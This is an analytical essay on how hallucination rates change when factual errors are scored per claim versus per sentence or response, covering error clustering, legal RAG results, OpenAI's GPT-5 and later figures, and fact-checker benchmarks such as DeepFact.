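The Curie sentence has four claims, and the 2023 ChatGPT biographies had about 35 each. A long research report can easily have more than 100.

When errors are rare, the share of passages that fail is roughly the number of claims per passage times the claim error rate. With ten claims and an error rate of 1%, 9.6% of passages fail. As errors become common, this estimate becomes too high, because a passage with three false claims counts as only one failure.

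The rule also changes the gap between two models' scores. Models with 95% and 90% precision are five points apart when scored by claim and 15 points apart when scored by four-claim sentence. If both write 100-claim reports and each report is scored as a whole, almost every report fails and the two models look equally bad. For 90% of its passages to be error-free, a model needs a precision of 97.4% when each passage has four claims, 99.7% when it has 35, and 99.9% when it has 100.

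Good models reach about that precision on some tests. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 documentation, gives error rates of about 1% or less for the best models on prompts asking for biographies and other detailed answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that these are claim-level rates. At 1%, the formula predicts that 30% of 35-claim biographies would still have at least one error.

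### Errors that fall together

The formula assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that we know an answer has ten sentences of four claims each, and that four of the 40 claims are false, so precision is 90%. The sentence-level score can be anywhere from 60%, if the false claims are in four different sentences, to 90%, if they are all in the same sentence.

For sentences with equal numbers of claims, the general limits are

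1 − n(1 − p) ≤ share of clean sentences ≤ p

If every sentence has n claims and the claim-level precision is p, the share of sentences that pass is between 1 − n(1 − p), or zero if that is negative, and p. A failing sentence has at least one false claim and at most n. The share that fail is therefore largest, at n(1 − p), when each failing sentence has only one false claim, and smallest, at 1 − p, when all n of its claims are false. For passages of ten claims and a precision of 90%, the limits are 0% and 90%, so the claim-level score alone gives very little information about how many long passages have no false claims.

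Errors often cluster. A model that confuses Marie Curie with her daughter Irène will probably get the birthplace, birth year and prizes all wrong. A model with little information about an obscure person will make more errors throughout that person's biography than in a famous person's. In both cases, several errors fall in the same passage, which would fail with just one.

A small extension of the formula shows how much this helps. If the claims stand or fall together in a share c of the sentences and are independent in the rest, the share of clean sentences is

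c · p + (1 − c) · pⁿ

For p = 0.9 and n = 4, this gives 66% when c is 0, 78% when c is 0.5 and 90% when c is 1. Errors can also spread out, which moves the score toward the lower limit, if each sentence has one difficult detail, such as a date, and the model gets everything else right.

The gap between the two scores also depends on how claims are spread across sentences. A sentence with only one claim gets the same score under either rule. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being false, the expected share of sentences with no false claims is 66% when every sentence has four claims, but 69% when half have one claim and half have seven. Uneven sentences can even make the all-or-nothing score the higher of the two. If nine sentences each make one true claim and a tenth makes six false ones, 60% of the claims are true (nine of 15), but 90% of the sentences have no false claims.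 This can't happen if the claim-level score is the average of each sentence's percentage of true claims, because a sentence with a false claim then adds at least 0 to the claim-level score and exactly 0 to the all-or-nothing score.

Older data already show strong clustering. The ChatGPT biographies studied by Min and colleagues had a precision of 58.3%. If every sentence had four independent claims, 85% of sentences would be mixed, 12% fully supported and 3% fully unsupported. Only about 40% were mixed, so far more sentences were fully supported or fully unsupported than independence would predict. If each sentence had four claims, between 28% and 48% of sentences would be fully supported. An all-or-nothing rule would then have lowered ChatGPT's score by 10 to 30 points, compared with the 47 that the formula predicts. This is a rough estimate, since real sentences vary in length and a one-claim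 sentence can't be mixed.

False claims also cluster within responses in Wang and colleagues' collection. The responses average seven checkable claims each. If errors were independent, 86% of the responses would contain at least one false claim, but only 56% do.

### Eight legal question-answering systems

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports both rates for the same answers, along with the number of claims per answer. Das and colleagues tested systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer from passages found by searching a collection of documents. They combined two search methods, BM25 and E5, with four language models. They asked each system 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about a national civil code.

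They count every unsupported claim as a hallucination, and an answer fails if it has at least one. They also report stricter definitions that count only contradictory claims. The table gives their GDPR results. The "expected" column is calculated as 1 − pⁿ from the averages in the two columns before it.

| System | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims | Failing answers, expected | Failing answers, measured | Contradictory claims | Answers with a contradictory claim |
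|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3 8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 39% | 29.5% | 3.5% | 20.8% |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 29% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 20.8% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 33% | 30.9% | 2.3% | 14.7% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 24% | 20.1% | 0.9% | 10.7% |
| E5 + Llama 3 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 60% | 48.3% | 3.4% | 24.1% |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 25% | 21.5% | 2.6% | 10.7% |
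| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 19% | 20.1% | 2.5% | 11.4% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 42% | 36.2% | 1.5% | 5.3% |

The answer-level rate is between about 4 and 13 times the claim-level rate. The formula estimates the answer-level rate fairly well. It overestimates failures for seven of the eight systems, as expected if errors cluster, but usually by less than ten points.

The all-or-nothing rule lowers scores most for the system that writes the most claims. GPT-5 with BM25 had half the claim error rate of GPT-4 with E5, but both failed on 20.1% of the answers. GPT-5's answers contained more than twice as many claims, so each one had more chances to fail. The rule can also reverse a ranking. With BM25, GPT-4 had a lower claim error rate than Mixtral (2.9% against 3.4%), but 46 of its answers failed, compared with 30 of Mixtral's.

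Das and colleagues also counted the unsupported claims in each answer, which shows the clustering. GPT-5 with BM25 made 51 unsupported claims, which fell in 30 answers. If those claims had been spread randomly among the 149 answers, about 43 answers would have failed. GPT-4 with E5 made only 33 unsupported claims, but they were spread almost randomly and also caused 30 answers to fail. The two systems therefore get the same answer-level score, even though GPT-5 with BM25 made about 50% more errors.

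Across both bodies of law, about 61% of the failing answers had exactly one unsupported claim. Das and colleagues conclude that most hallucinations are isolated, but they also found a few answers with eight or nine unsupported claims.

On the civil code, the errors clustered more. Llama 3 with BM25 averaged 6.1 claims per answer, and 17.9% of its claims were unsupported. The formula predicts that 70% of its answers would fail, but only 45.8% did. Questions with false premises are one likely cause. In one example, the user asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, but the law has no such requirement. An answer that accepts the premise will describe the registry, so one mistake will make several claims fail. On the five false-premise questions about the civil code, an average of 56% of the claims in this system's answers were unsupported, and four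 of the five answers failed. Five questions are too few for a reliable rate, though.

The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Das and colleagues repeated the test with 142 new questions written by a legal expert, half of them about the GDPR. For Llama 3 with E5, the share of unsupported claims in GDPR answers rose from 9.5% to 12.6%, while the share of failing answers fell from 48.3% to 25.4%. The answers to the new questions were shorter, averaging 5.8 claims instead of 9.2, and their errors were concentrated in a smaller share of answers.

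Counting only contradictions also changes how the systems rank. GPT-5 with E5 has the second-highest rate of failing answers on the GDPR (36.2%) but the lowest rate of answers with a contradictory claim (5.3%), so most of its unsupported claims must have been inconclusive. A user who mainly fears false statements of law might choose this system, but one who wants the documents to support every statement would avoid it.

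The contradiction-only figures need some caution. Every contradictory claim is also an unsupported claim, so the share of answers with a contradictory claim can't exceed the share with an unsupported one. Yet it does in five of the 16 combinations of system and law. In the clearest case, GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, 16.6% of answers contain a contradictory claim but only 8.3% contain an unsupported one. Das and colleagues don't explain this. The two sets of figures may come from different sets of verdicts, in which case even the other 11 pairs aren't strictly comparable. The unsupported-claim figures are more reliable because they can be reproduced from the published counts of unsupported claims per answer.

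### OpenAI's GPT-5 chart

The formula does much worse on the four pairs of figures that OpenAI published for GPT-5 and its predecessors. The chart also gives the average number of correct claims per response, which can be used to estimate the total number of claims. For example, o3 averaged 7.7 correct claims per response, and 12.7% of its claims were incorrect, so its responses averaged about 8.8 claims (7.7 / 0.873). The table adds the share of responses that would contain an error of any kind if errors were independent.

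| Model | Estimated claims per response | Incorrect claims | Responses with any error, expected | Responses with a major error, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 7.5 | 4.5% | 29% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 6.5 | 9.6% | 48% | 11.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.8 | 12.7% | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 12.9% | 66% | 20.6% |

The measured rates are between a third and a sixth of the expected ones. Clustering could explain part of the difference, but the response-level rate also counts only major errors. That makes it much more lenient than a true all-or-nothing rule and could explain part of the difference too.

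If errors didn't cluster within responses, the figures would imply that about 22% of o3's errors and about 14% of gpt-5-thinking's were major. If every error were major, the figures would imply extreme clustering. The truth is probably between these two cases, but the chart doesn't give the share of responses with an error of any kind, which would settle the question.

o3 and GPT-4o swap places between the two measured columns, but severity need not be the reason. o3 wrote about one more claim per response, which is enough to make the formula predict the same reversal, with 70% of o3's responses containing an error and 66% of GPT-4o's. The claim-level difference is only 0.2 points, though, so chance could also have produced the swap.

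An improvement can also look larger when errors are counted by response instead of by claim. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking's claim error rate was 65% lower than o3's, and that it had 78% fewer responses with a major error. For gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o, the reductions were 26% and 44%, respectively.

An ordinary all-or-nothing rule with independent errors would give the opposite result. If two models write responses of the same length, the response error rate always falls by a smaller percentage than the claim error rate, because some of the removed errors were in responses that still contain others. The GPT-5 models wrote slightly shorter responses, but not by enough to explain the difference. Using the estimated lengths, the formula predicts a 58% reduction for gpt-5-thinking, compared with the 78% that OpenAI measured. Either major errors became rarer faster than minor ones,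 or the remaining errors clustered more. The first would be a real improvement that the claim-level rate understates. (All of these figures also depend on an automatic grader, which agreed with human judges on 75% of claims.)

### Why claims can improve more than responses

The pattern reverses for GPT-5.4, released in 2026. OpenAI tested it on prompts for which users had flagged factual errors. Compared with GPT-5.2, its individual claims were 33% less likely to be false, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain an error. This time, the response-level figure counts errors of any kind.

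Saturation could produce this difference. When most responses contain several errors, removing a third of the errors still leaves many responses with at least one. The following table illustrates this without using OpenAI's data. It assumes ten independent claims per response and cuts the claim error rate by a third in every row.

| Claim error rate | Responses with an error, before | Responses with an error, after | Reduction in failing responses |
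|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% to 1% | 14% | 10% | 32% |
| 6% to 4% | 46% | 34% | 27% |
| 15% to 10% | 80% | 65% | 19% |
| 30% to 20% | 97% | 89% | 8% |

The third row is close to the published pair. An error rate of 15% would be very high for a recent model on ordinary prompts, but less surprising on prompts that users had flagged. In the first row, where errors are rare, the two reductions are almost the same.

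Longer responses could have the same effect without any saturation. If errors were rare and GPT-5.4 wrote about 22% more claims per response than GPT-5.2, a 33% lower claim error rate would reduce failing responses by only about 18%. Errors could also have become less clustered. If GPT-5.4 mostly avoided second and third errors within a response, its claim error rate would fall more than the share of its responses with any error. OpenAI didn't report the absolute error rates or the number of claims per response, so readers can't tell which explanation is correct.

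"33% fewer false claims" and "18% fewer responses with errors" are consistent because the first counts claims and the second counts whole responses. The first improvement helps someone looking for one particular fact, but someone who wants to forward the whole response without checking it benefits only from the second.

### Announcements that give only one unit

OpenAI sometimes publishes only an answer-level rate, as in *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), which gives the share of ChatGPT answers without errors. With web search, it was 93.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 91.2% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Without search, the figures were 88.0% and 87.3%. A note adds that claim-level error rates are far lower because most responses contain many claims. If answers had about eight claims each and errors were independent, the 6.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking answers with an error when using search would correspond to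 a claim error rate of about 0.8%.

The same announcement reports a 30% reduction in responses with errors when the model uses search. That is correct, since the rate fell from 8.8% to 6.1%, but the share of error-free responses rose by only 2.7 percentage points. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. The system card measures the percentage of claims with an error and the percentage of responses with a major error, so it may not describe the same test. But even the same two rates can support both descriptions, depending on whether the writer compares the responses with errors or those without.

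By mid-2026, OpenAI's main factuality test no longer included the claim-level rate. For conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 documentation reports whether the new response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same two measures. It reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and significantly fewer repeated ones, with the largest improvements at very low reasoning settings. OpenAI warns that the test conversations are especially likely to produce hallucinations, so the error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use.

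The first measure penalizes long responses, as the formula describes, because a model that writes more has more chances to make an error. The second checks for one known error, and adding other claims doesn't make that error more likely. It is more like a claim-level check, but on a single claim that users chose. A model can also pass it by leaving the topic out or by making a different mistake. Because the conversations come from earlier models' failures, the second measure may also favor any new model whose mistakes differ from theirs.

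The terms have also changed. In the GPT-5 system card, "hallucination rate" means the percentage of claims with a minor or major error. In the cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, "response-level hallucination rate" means the percentage of responses with any error. Together with the earlier response-level rate for major errors, that makes three measures in about a year, and plotting them on one line would show changes unrelated to the models.

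OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark", but does not state the unit scored. The benchmark may measure errors about the models' own capabilities rather than about the world, since the announcement states elsewhere that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities, which is roughly the ratio between the two scores.

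Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the figures also changed on launch day. Archived copies of the announcement first gave 4.2% and 12.2%, then 2% and 9.4%, and OpenAI later restored the original numbers. The company attributed the changes to fixes and normal variation between test runs. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

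It is unclear whether the benchmark's figures are percentages of claims or of responses, and that matters more than the change from 4.2% to 2%. Suppose the benchmark did measure factual errors and each response had ten independent claims. If 4.2% of claims were wrong, about 35% of responses would contain an error. But if 4.2% is the share of responses with an error, only about 0.4% of claims would be wrong.

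## What happens to a fact-checker's own mistakes when its verdicts are combined?

The formula pⁿ accounts for the writer's errors but assumes that the fact-checker makes none. Real fact-checkers do make errors, and an all-or-nothing rule compounds them just as it compounds the writer's. If the Curie sentence correctly dated the chemistry prize to 1911, all four of its claims would be true, but the sentence would still fail if the fact-checker wrongly rejected any one of them.

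### From claim errors to sentence errors

Let a be the probability that a verifier passes a true claim, and b the probability that it passes a false one. If its verdicts on different claims are independent, a sentence with n true claims passes with probability

aⁿ

and a sentence with one false claim among its n claims passes with probability

aⁿ⁻¹ · b

Suppose the verifier accepts a true claim with probability a = 0.9 and a false claim with probability b = 0.2, and a four-claim sentence passes only if every claim is accepted. A true sentence then passes with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.66, and a sentence with one false claim passes with probability 0.9³ · 0.2 = 0.15. The verifier wrongly rejects 10% of true claims but 34% of true sentences. It catches 80% of false claims and 85% of sentences that contain one. The extra five points come from sentences in which the verifier missed the false claim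 but wrongly rejected at least one true claim.

The next table keeps the same verifier and changes only the number of claims. The last column assumes that 60% of the sentences are true and that each of the others has one false claim.

| Claims per sentence | True sentences that pass | Sentences with one false claim that fail | Accuracy on sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 86% |
| 2 | 81% | 82% | 81% |
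| 4 | 66% | 85% | 74% |
| 8 | 43% | 90% | 62% |
| 12 | 28% | 94% | 54% |

At 12 claims per sentence, the checker is less accurate than a program that passes every sentence, which would be right 60% of the time. Its precision, the share of passed sentences that are true, is 87% in every row. Each extra true claim multiplies both pass rates by a, so the ratio between them doesn't depend on the number of claims. A strict rule therefore tends to produce low recall with ordinary precision when the checker is decent but imperfect.

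The verifier's mistakes also lower the writer's score. If every sentence in a response is true and contains four claims, this verifier scores the response at 90% by claim and 66% by sentence. A reader who saw only the second figure might conclude that a third of the sentences contained errors.

A more forgiving rule might pass a four-claim sentence even if one claim fails. Under that rule, the same verifier passes 95% of the true sentences, but it also passes 78% of the sentences with a false claim. A verifier this accurate does better with the strict rule.

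Wrong rejections, like a writer's errors, do less damage when they cluster. This can happen when a search finds nothing about an obscure person and the fact-checker rejects every claim about them.

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of the formula for the sentences of a summary, assuming the fact-checker has the same error rate ε on true and false sentences (a = 1 − ε and b = ε). These mistakes affect the minimum more than the mean.

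Because of this difference in sensitivity, a checker that makes enough mistakes will correlate better with the reference labels if it averages its sentence verdicts than if it applies the all-or-nothing rule, even when the labels follow that rule exactly. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this would begin at a sentence error rate of 17.5% on one of their benchmarks and 32.2% on another. On the other two, it would not happen at any error rate below 50%. The most accurate of their five models misjudged 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the least accurate misjudged up to 29%. All five stayed below the thresholds, but a less accurate checker might exceed them.

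Whether a fact-checker's mistakes make a sentence more likely to fail or to pass depends on the rule for combining its verdicts. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) studies multiple-choice questions whose answer options join two statements with "and" or "or". An "and" option fails if the model rejects either of its true parts, while a correct "or" option passes as long as the model accepts one part that supports it. With the verifier above, a sentence that joins two true claims with "and" passes 81% of the time. A sentence that offers one true and one false alternative passes 92% of the time under an "or" rule, because it fails only if the verifier rejects both.

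### Wrong labels are worse than no labels

A language model that combines verdicts doesn't have to apply a strict rule, so it could in principle discount a doubtful verdict. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* tests how well this works on 399 rumors posted on Twitter during five breaking news events. GPT-3.5 split the rumors into 1,169 smaller claims, about three per rumor. Annotators labeled each smaller claim true, false or unverified, using news articles from around the time of the event, and marked the passages that decided the label.

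A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters judged whether each rumor was true or false. Each small claim was followed either by its own passages or by all the evidence on the rumor, repeated each time. The model was also given the annotators' correct labels, labels predicted by one of two automatic systems, or no labels. The table shows macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for true and false rumors. Without any small claims, the model scored 0.564.

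| Labels on the small claims | Each claim with its own passages | All evidence repeated for every claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.627 | 0.587 |
| No labels | 0.549 | 0.581 |
| Predicted by the same Qwen model | 0.596 | 0.434 |
| Predicted by a graph neural network | 0.584 | 0.442 |

Correct labels improved the score by six points with matching passages and by two with repeated evidence, though the two-point gain could be chance. The case in the lower right of the table is the most realistic, because a working fact-checker has neither an annotator's labels nor hand-picked passages. There the score fell to about 0.44, well below the model's score without any small claims. It was also lower than the 0.581 with no labels, so the model seems to have followed wrong labels when the evidence it was given could have corrected them.

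The figures for predicted labels are rough. They come from a test set with only 240 small claims, and one figure (0.584) varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.12.

The two label predictors made different mistakes. The Qwen model labeled 24% of the small claims false, though only about 9% were, and roughly 72% of its "false" labels were wrong. The graph network labeled only 5% false but left 35% unverified, against 16% for Qwen. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* concludes that abstaining does less damage than committing to a wrong verdict. Its scores don't establish that, because the graph network, which abstained more, did only marginally worse than Qwen with matched passages and only marginally better with repeated evidence. They do show that a predictor's accuracy on small claims is a poor guide to its usefulness, since Qwen labeled those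 claims considerably better (a macro-F1 of 57% against 46%) but its labels led to about the same final result.

Caution would bring no such benefit under the ordered rule with merged labels, because an inconclusive verdict on a true claim fails the sentence just as a contradictory one does. A verifier that abstains on 35% of claims would pass at most 27% of three-claim sentences if its abstentions were independent, even if it never called a true claim false.

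Repeated evidence also lowered scores when the model received the small claims without labels. On MMM-Fact, a large fact-checking dataset covering many subjects, adding the small claims lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On a set of claims about COVID-19, the drop was about one point and could be due to chance.

### DeepFact: one label per sentence

Huang and colleagues provide the most direct test of sentence verdicts, using a benchmark of 621 test sentences from 15 research reports written by AI agents. The reports cover control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. PhD students wrote the research questions in areas where they had published, and three agent systems produced the reports. Each student chose the reports they felt most confident about checking.

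Huang and colleagues favored sentences that were important to a report's argument or that an automatic checker had flagged, so the sample is not random. They also planted errors in 120 sentences. One edit credited each of two papers with the other's finding, and another changed "about one per 1,000 cells" to "one in every 300". These 120 sentences, along with 23 known to be supported, served as hidden test items. Of all the sentences without planted errors, including those 23, 27% were unsupported.

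The label definitions follow the ordered rule, and contradictory and inconclusive sentences both count as unsupported in scoring. The experts judged each sentence as a whole, with the report available for context, so the labels are not based on a list of atomic claims.

The experts first labeled the sentences alone, then reviewed the labels in three audits. In each audit, an AI checker gave its own verdict on every sentence with reasons, and the experts could change the current label if the checker's evidence was stronger. The checkers were, in order, SmolAgents on GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1 and DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5. SmolAgents is a general-purpose agent that can send a helper to browse the web, and DeepFact-Eval is Huang and colleagues' own checker.

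The experts' accuracy on the known-answer sentences rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first audit, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The published shares for the first audit translate into counts that show how this happened:

- The experts had been wrong and the agent right on 40 sentences. The experts corrected 32 of them.
- The experts had been right and the agent wrong on 23. The experts kept the right answer on 19 and gave it up on 4.
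- Both had been wrong on 16, and all 16 stayed wrong.

The last group matters for the scores below. An audit begins with a disagreement, so it can't find a mistake that the experts and the agent share.

### How claim verdicts became sentence verdicts

DeepFact-Eval gives one verdict per sentence. It uses the whole report as context and writes several search queries. It then summarizes the documents it finds, generates follow-up questions about details the summaries left out, and searches again if there is still not enough evidence. This costs about $1.16 per sentence on GPT-4.1.

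Huang and colleagues used the ordered rule to convert the claim verdicts of VeriScore, FIRE and FactCheck-GPT into sentence verdicts. For SAFE, a sentence failed if any claim was "not supported". Irrelevant claims had no effect unless every claim in the sentence was irrelevant, in which case the sentence counted as an error by SAFE. The number of such sentences isn't published, so nobody can work out how much they lowered SAFE's score.

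FIRE doesn't split text into claims, so Huang and colleagues put a claim extractor based on GPT-4.1 in front of it. Any claim that this extractor invented or stripped of its context counted as an error for FIRE. Huang and colleagues also list three possible verdicts for FIRE, while the original system had to choose between true and false. The added verdict is "not enough evidence", so a true claim can fail by receiving that verdict as well as by being judged false.

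The conversion is fair in the sense that the reference labels follow the same rule, so a checker that extracted and judged every claim correctly would score 100%. The older checkers lose points in the conversion only because their claim lists or claim verdicts contain errors.

### Passing every sentence would beat the older checkers

The first three columns of figures are published, and the last two are calculated from them. Precision and recall refer to supported sentences. All the systems ran on GPT-4.1. GPT-Researcher is a research agent that Huang and colleagues repurposed as a checker. Like DeepFact-Eval, it judges whole sentences.

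| Checker | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Unsupported sentences caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | 80% | 60% |
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | 77% | 57% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% | 59% | 59% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 67.7% | 51.2% | 61% | 56% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | 22% | 60% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | 76% | 82% |
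| Always "supported" | 61% | 61% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The last row requires the share of sentences that are supported, which the other figures imply. If A is accuracy, P precision and R recall, the share is

s = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

For FIRE, this gives 0.415 / 0.676 = 0.61, and the other rows give 61% to 63%. The description of the benchmark leads to nearly the same figure. The 120 planted errors plus 27% of the other 501 sentences make about 255 unsupported sentences, which leaves 59% supported. (SmolAgents is missing from the table because its published figures imply a share of only 41%. They may describe the unsupported sentences by mistake.)

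A program that always answered "supported" would therefore be right about 61% of the time, more often than any of the four older checkers, but it would never find an error.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported sentences that a checker passes and the share of unsupported sentences that it catches, so it doesn't reward a checker for favoring the more common label. Any program that always gives the same answer scores 50%. All four older checkers score a little above that. SAFE moves ahead of FIRE, but by less than two points, which is too small a difference to rank them on 621 sentences. GPT-Researcher leads SAFE by 13 points in plain accuracy, but that lead disappears in balanced accuracy.

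DeepFact-Eval leads the four traditional checkers by both plain and balanced accuracy. The version that Huang and colleagues published in July 2026 reports a lead of 24.9 points in plain accuracy over FIRE, the best of the four by that measure. By balanced accuracy, the best of the four is SAFE, and DeepFact-Eval leads it by about 22 points.

DeepFact-Eval outscores VeriScore and SAFE almost entirely because it correctly passes more supported sentences. It catches 76% of unsupported sentences, about as many as VeriScore and slightly fewer than SAFE, but it wrongly fails only 12% of supported sentences, compared with 59% for SAFE. More than half of the sentences SAFE flags are supported, so someone using it to find errors in a report would spend most of their time on false alarms. FIRE and FactCheck-GPT do worse than DeepFact-Eval on both kinds of sentence.

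### Is the rule to blame, or the evidence?

The formula aⁿ predicts low recall. If every sentence had four claims and the verdicts were independent, a verifier that passes 78% of true claims would have VeriScore's recall of 37% (0.78⁴ = 0.37). For FIRE, the same calculation gives a pass rate of 87%. Neither rate would be bad for single claims. Huang and colleagues don't report how many claims each checker extracted per sentence, so four is only a plausible guess.

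Published results for FIRE support the guess a little. Xie and colleagues tested it on 631 single claims from Wang and colleagues' collection. With GPT-4o-mini, it passed 84% of the true claims and 26% of the false ones. If sentences had three claims each, a pass rate of 84% would give a sentence recall of 59%, close to FIRE's actual recall of 58.3% on the research reports. The match may be a coincidence, because the research reports were much harder material and were checked with a different language model. With GPT-4o, FIRE passed only 79% of the true claims, which would give a sentence recall of 49%.

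Huang and colleagues offer another explanation. The older checkers rely on search snippets, but Huang and colleagues argue that the evidence for a statement in a research report rarely appears in a single passage that a snippet could show. When the search finds no decisive evidence, the checker defaults to "unsupported". DeepFact-Eval reads, or at least summarizes, whole documents and runs queries about the details.

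The two explanations predict different things about unsupported sentences. In the simple model, a true sentence passes with probability aⁿ and a sentence with one false claim with probability aⁿ⁻¹ · b. Dividing the second by the first leaves b/a, whatever the number of claims. The strict rule lowers both pass rates by the same factor, so it can't change how well a checker separates true sentences from false ones by this ratio. A lower ratio means better separation:

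| Checker and material | Pass rate when true or supported | Pass rate when false or unsupported | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE with GPT-4o-mini, single claims | 84% | 26% | 0.31 |
| FIRE with GPT-4o, single claims | 79% | 21% | 0.27 |
| FIRE, research report sentences | 58% | 41% | 0.70 |
| FactCheck-GPT, research report sentences | 51% | 39% | 0.76 |
| VeriScore, research report sentences | 37% | 23% | 0.62 |
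| SAFE, research report sentences | 41% | 20% | 0.49 |
| DeepFact-Eval, research report sentences | 88% | 24% | 0.27 |

If the aggregation rule were the only problem, FIRE's ratio would have stayed near 0.3, but it more than doubled. FIRE must have been much worse at recognizing false claims in research reports than in ordinary chatbot answers. The model is crude, but even with the obvious corrections, the rule alone can't explain the increase. For example, FIRE should be more likely to fail a sentence that contains several false claims, which would lower the ratio.

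Relying on snippets is one likely reason for the poor separation. The planted errors are small changes to otherwise accurate statements, so a snippet on the right topic will often appear to confirm them. Splitting sentences into claims may also contribute. One altered sentence credits Forsberg and colleagues with a finding about mobile pieces of DNA that came from Guo and colleagues. If an extractor returns the finding without the names, it removes the error, and all the remaining claims are true.

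Two tests could separate these causes. In the first, DeepFact-Eval would judge each atomic claim with its usual evidence, and the ordered rule would combine the verdicts. If recall then fell toward 40%, the rule would explain most of the gap. Giving VeriScore whole documents instead of snippets would test the other explanation. Huang and colleagues ran neither test. They varied the language model, the number of sentences checked together, GPT-Researcher's search budget and the way the audits work.

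Even with a weaker open model, Qwen3-32B, DeepFact-Eval's accuracy was 72.5%, well above the older checkers on GPT-4.1. Its advantage therefore comes more from its procedure than from the language model. Judging whole sentences isn't enough by itself, though. GPT-Researcher does this, and it passes 99% of supported sentences but also 78% of unsupported ones, a ratio of 0.79. Huang and colleagues say this is because it tends to accept sources as support when they are merely on the same topic.

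The 25-point gap between DeepFact-Eval and FIRE on research reports doesn't appear on short, single claims about general knowledge. On 200 such claims from Wang and colleagues' collection, DeepFact-Eval matched the labels 82% of the time. FIRE's results on the full set of 631 work out to 79% with GPT-4o and about 82% with GPT-4o-mini. Huang and colleagues inspected DeepFact-Eval's 36 disagreements with the labels and judged that 32 were probably due to problems with the labels, so the true figures may be higher for both systems. Single claims need no combining and the evidence for these is easy to find, so the result fits both explanations.

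*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* ran a controlled test of the kind the benchmark lacks, although only on single claims. It checked the same 293 claims twice with the same 9-billion-parameter model. The first time, the system searched a small store of passages that annotators had picked out, so it was almost guaranteed to find the evidence. The second time, it searched about 20 million Wikipedia passages or a large archive of web pages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and more elaborate search strategies didn't recover the loss. Making evidence harder to find can therefore, by itself, lower a checker's accuracy by about as much as the gap between FIRE and DeepFact-Eval.

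Having complete evidence didn't prevent mistakes in the easy condition, either. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, and the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those 33 and gave a definite verdict on the other 18, which the program's safety checks overturned. In one case, the model correctly reasoned that a claim about Labor Day was refuted but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The program found no supporting passage to match that verdict and changed the answer to "not enough information".

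Those safety checks work like a small all-or-nothing rule, because a verdict has to pass every check that applies to it. Each check is therefore another chance to lose a correct answer. On the claims from *AVeriTeC*, the checks lowered accuracy by six percentage points, to 65.0%.

Both causes probably contribute to the results in DeepFact's table. Compounded mistakes can explain much of the low recall, but weak evidence, subtle errors and faulty splitting are needed to explain why the older checkers pass so many unsupported sentences. The published figures don't allow a more exact estimate of each cause's share.

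### Do the reference labels favor DeepFact-Eval?

DeepFact-Eval was the challenger in two of the three audits that produced the final labels. The experts could reject its arguments, and often rejected the agent's in the first audit, but a label could change only if the current challenger disputed it. In the second audit, with DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1, 247 sentences required expert work. The same system on the same language model disagrees with the final labels on about 103 sentences. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, since merging the contradictory and inconclusive labels removes some disagreements and a third audit followed. Still, some of the difference probably comes from labels that were changed to match DeepFact-Eval's verdicts. Those changes improved the benchmark where the verdicts were right, but where DeepFact-Eval persuaded an expert of something false, its error is now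 scored as correct.

Under the protocol, an auditor reviews a new checker's disagreements with the labels before anyone scores the checker. Huang and colleagues skipped this step for the older checkers, on the grounds that none of them outperformed DeepFact-Eval on the known-answer sentences. As a result, VeriScore lost a point wherever it was right and the label was wrong.

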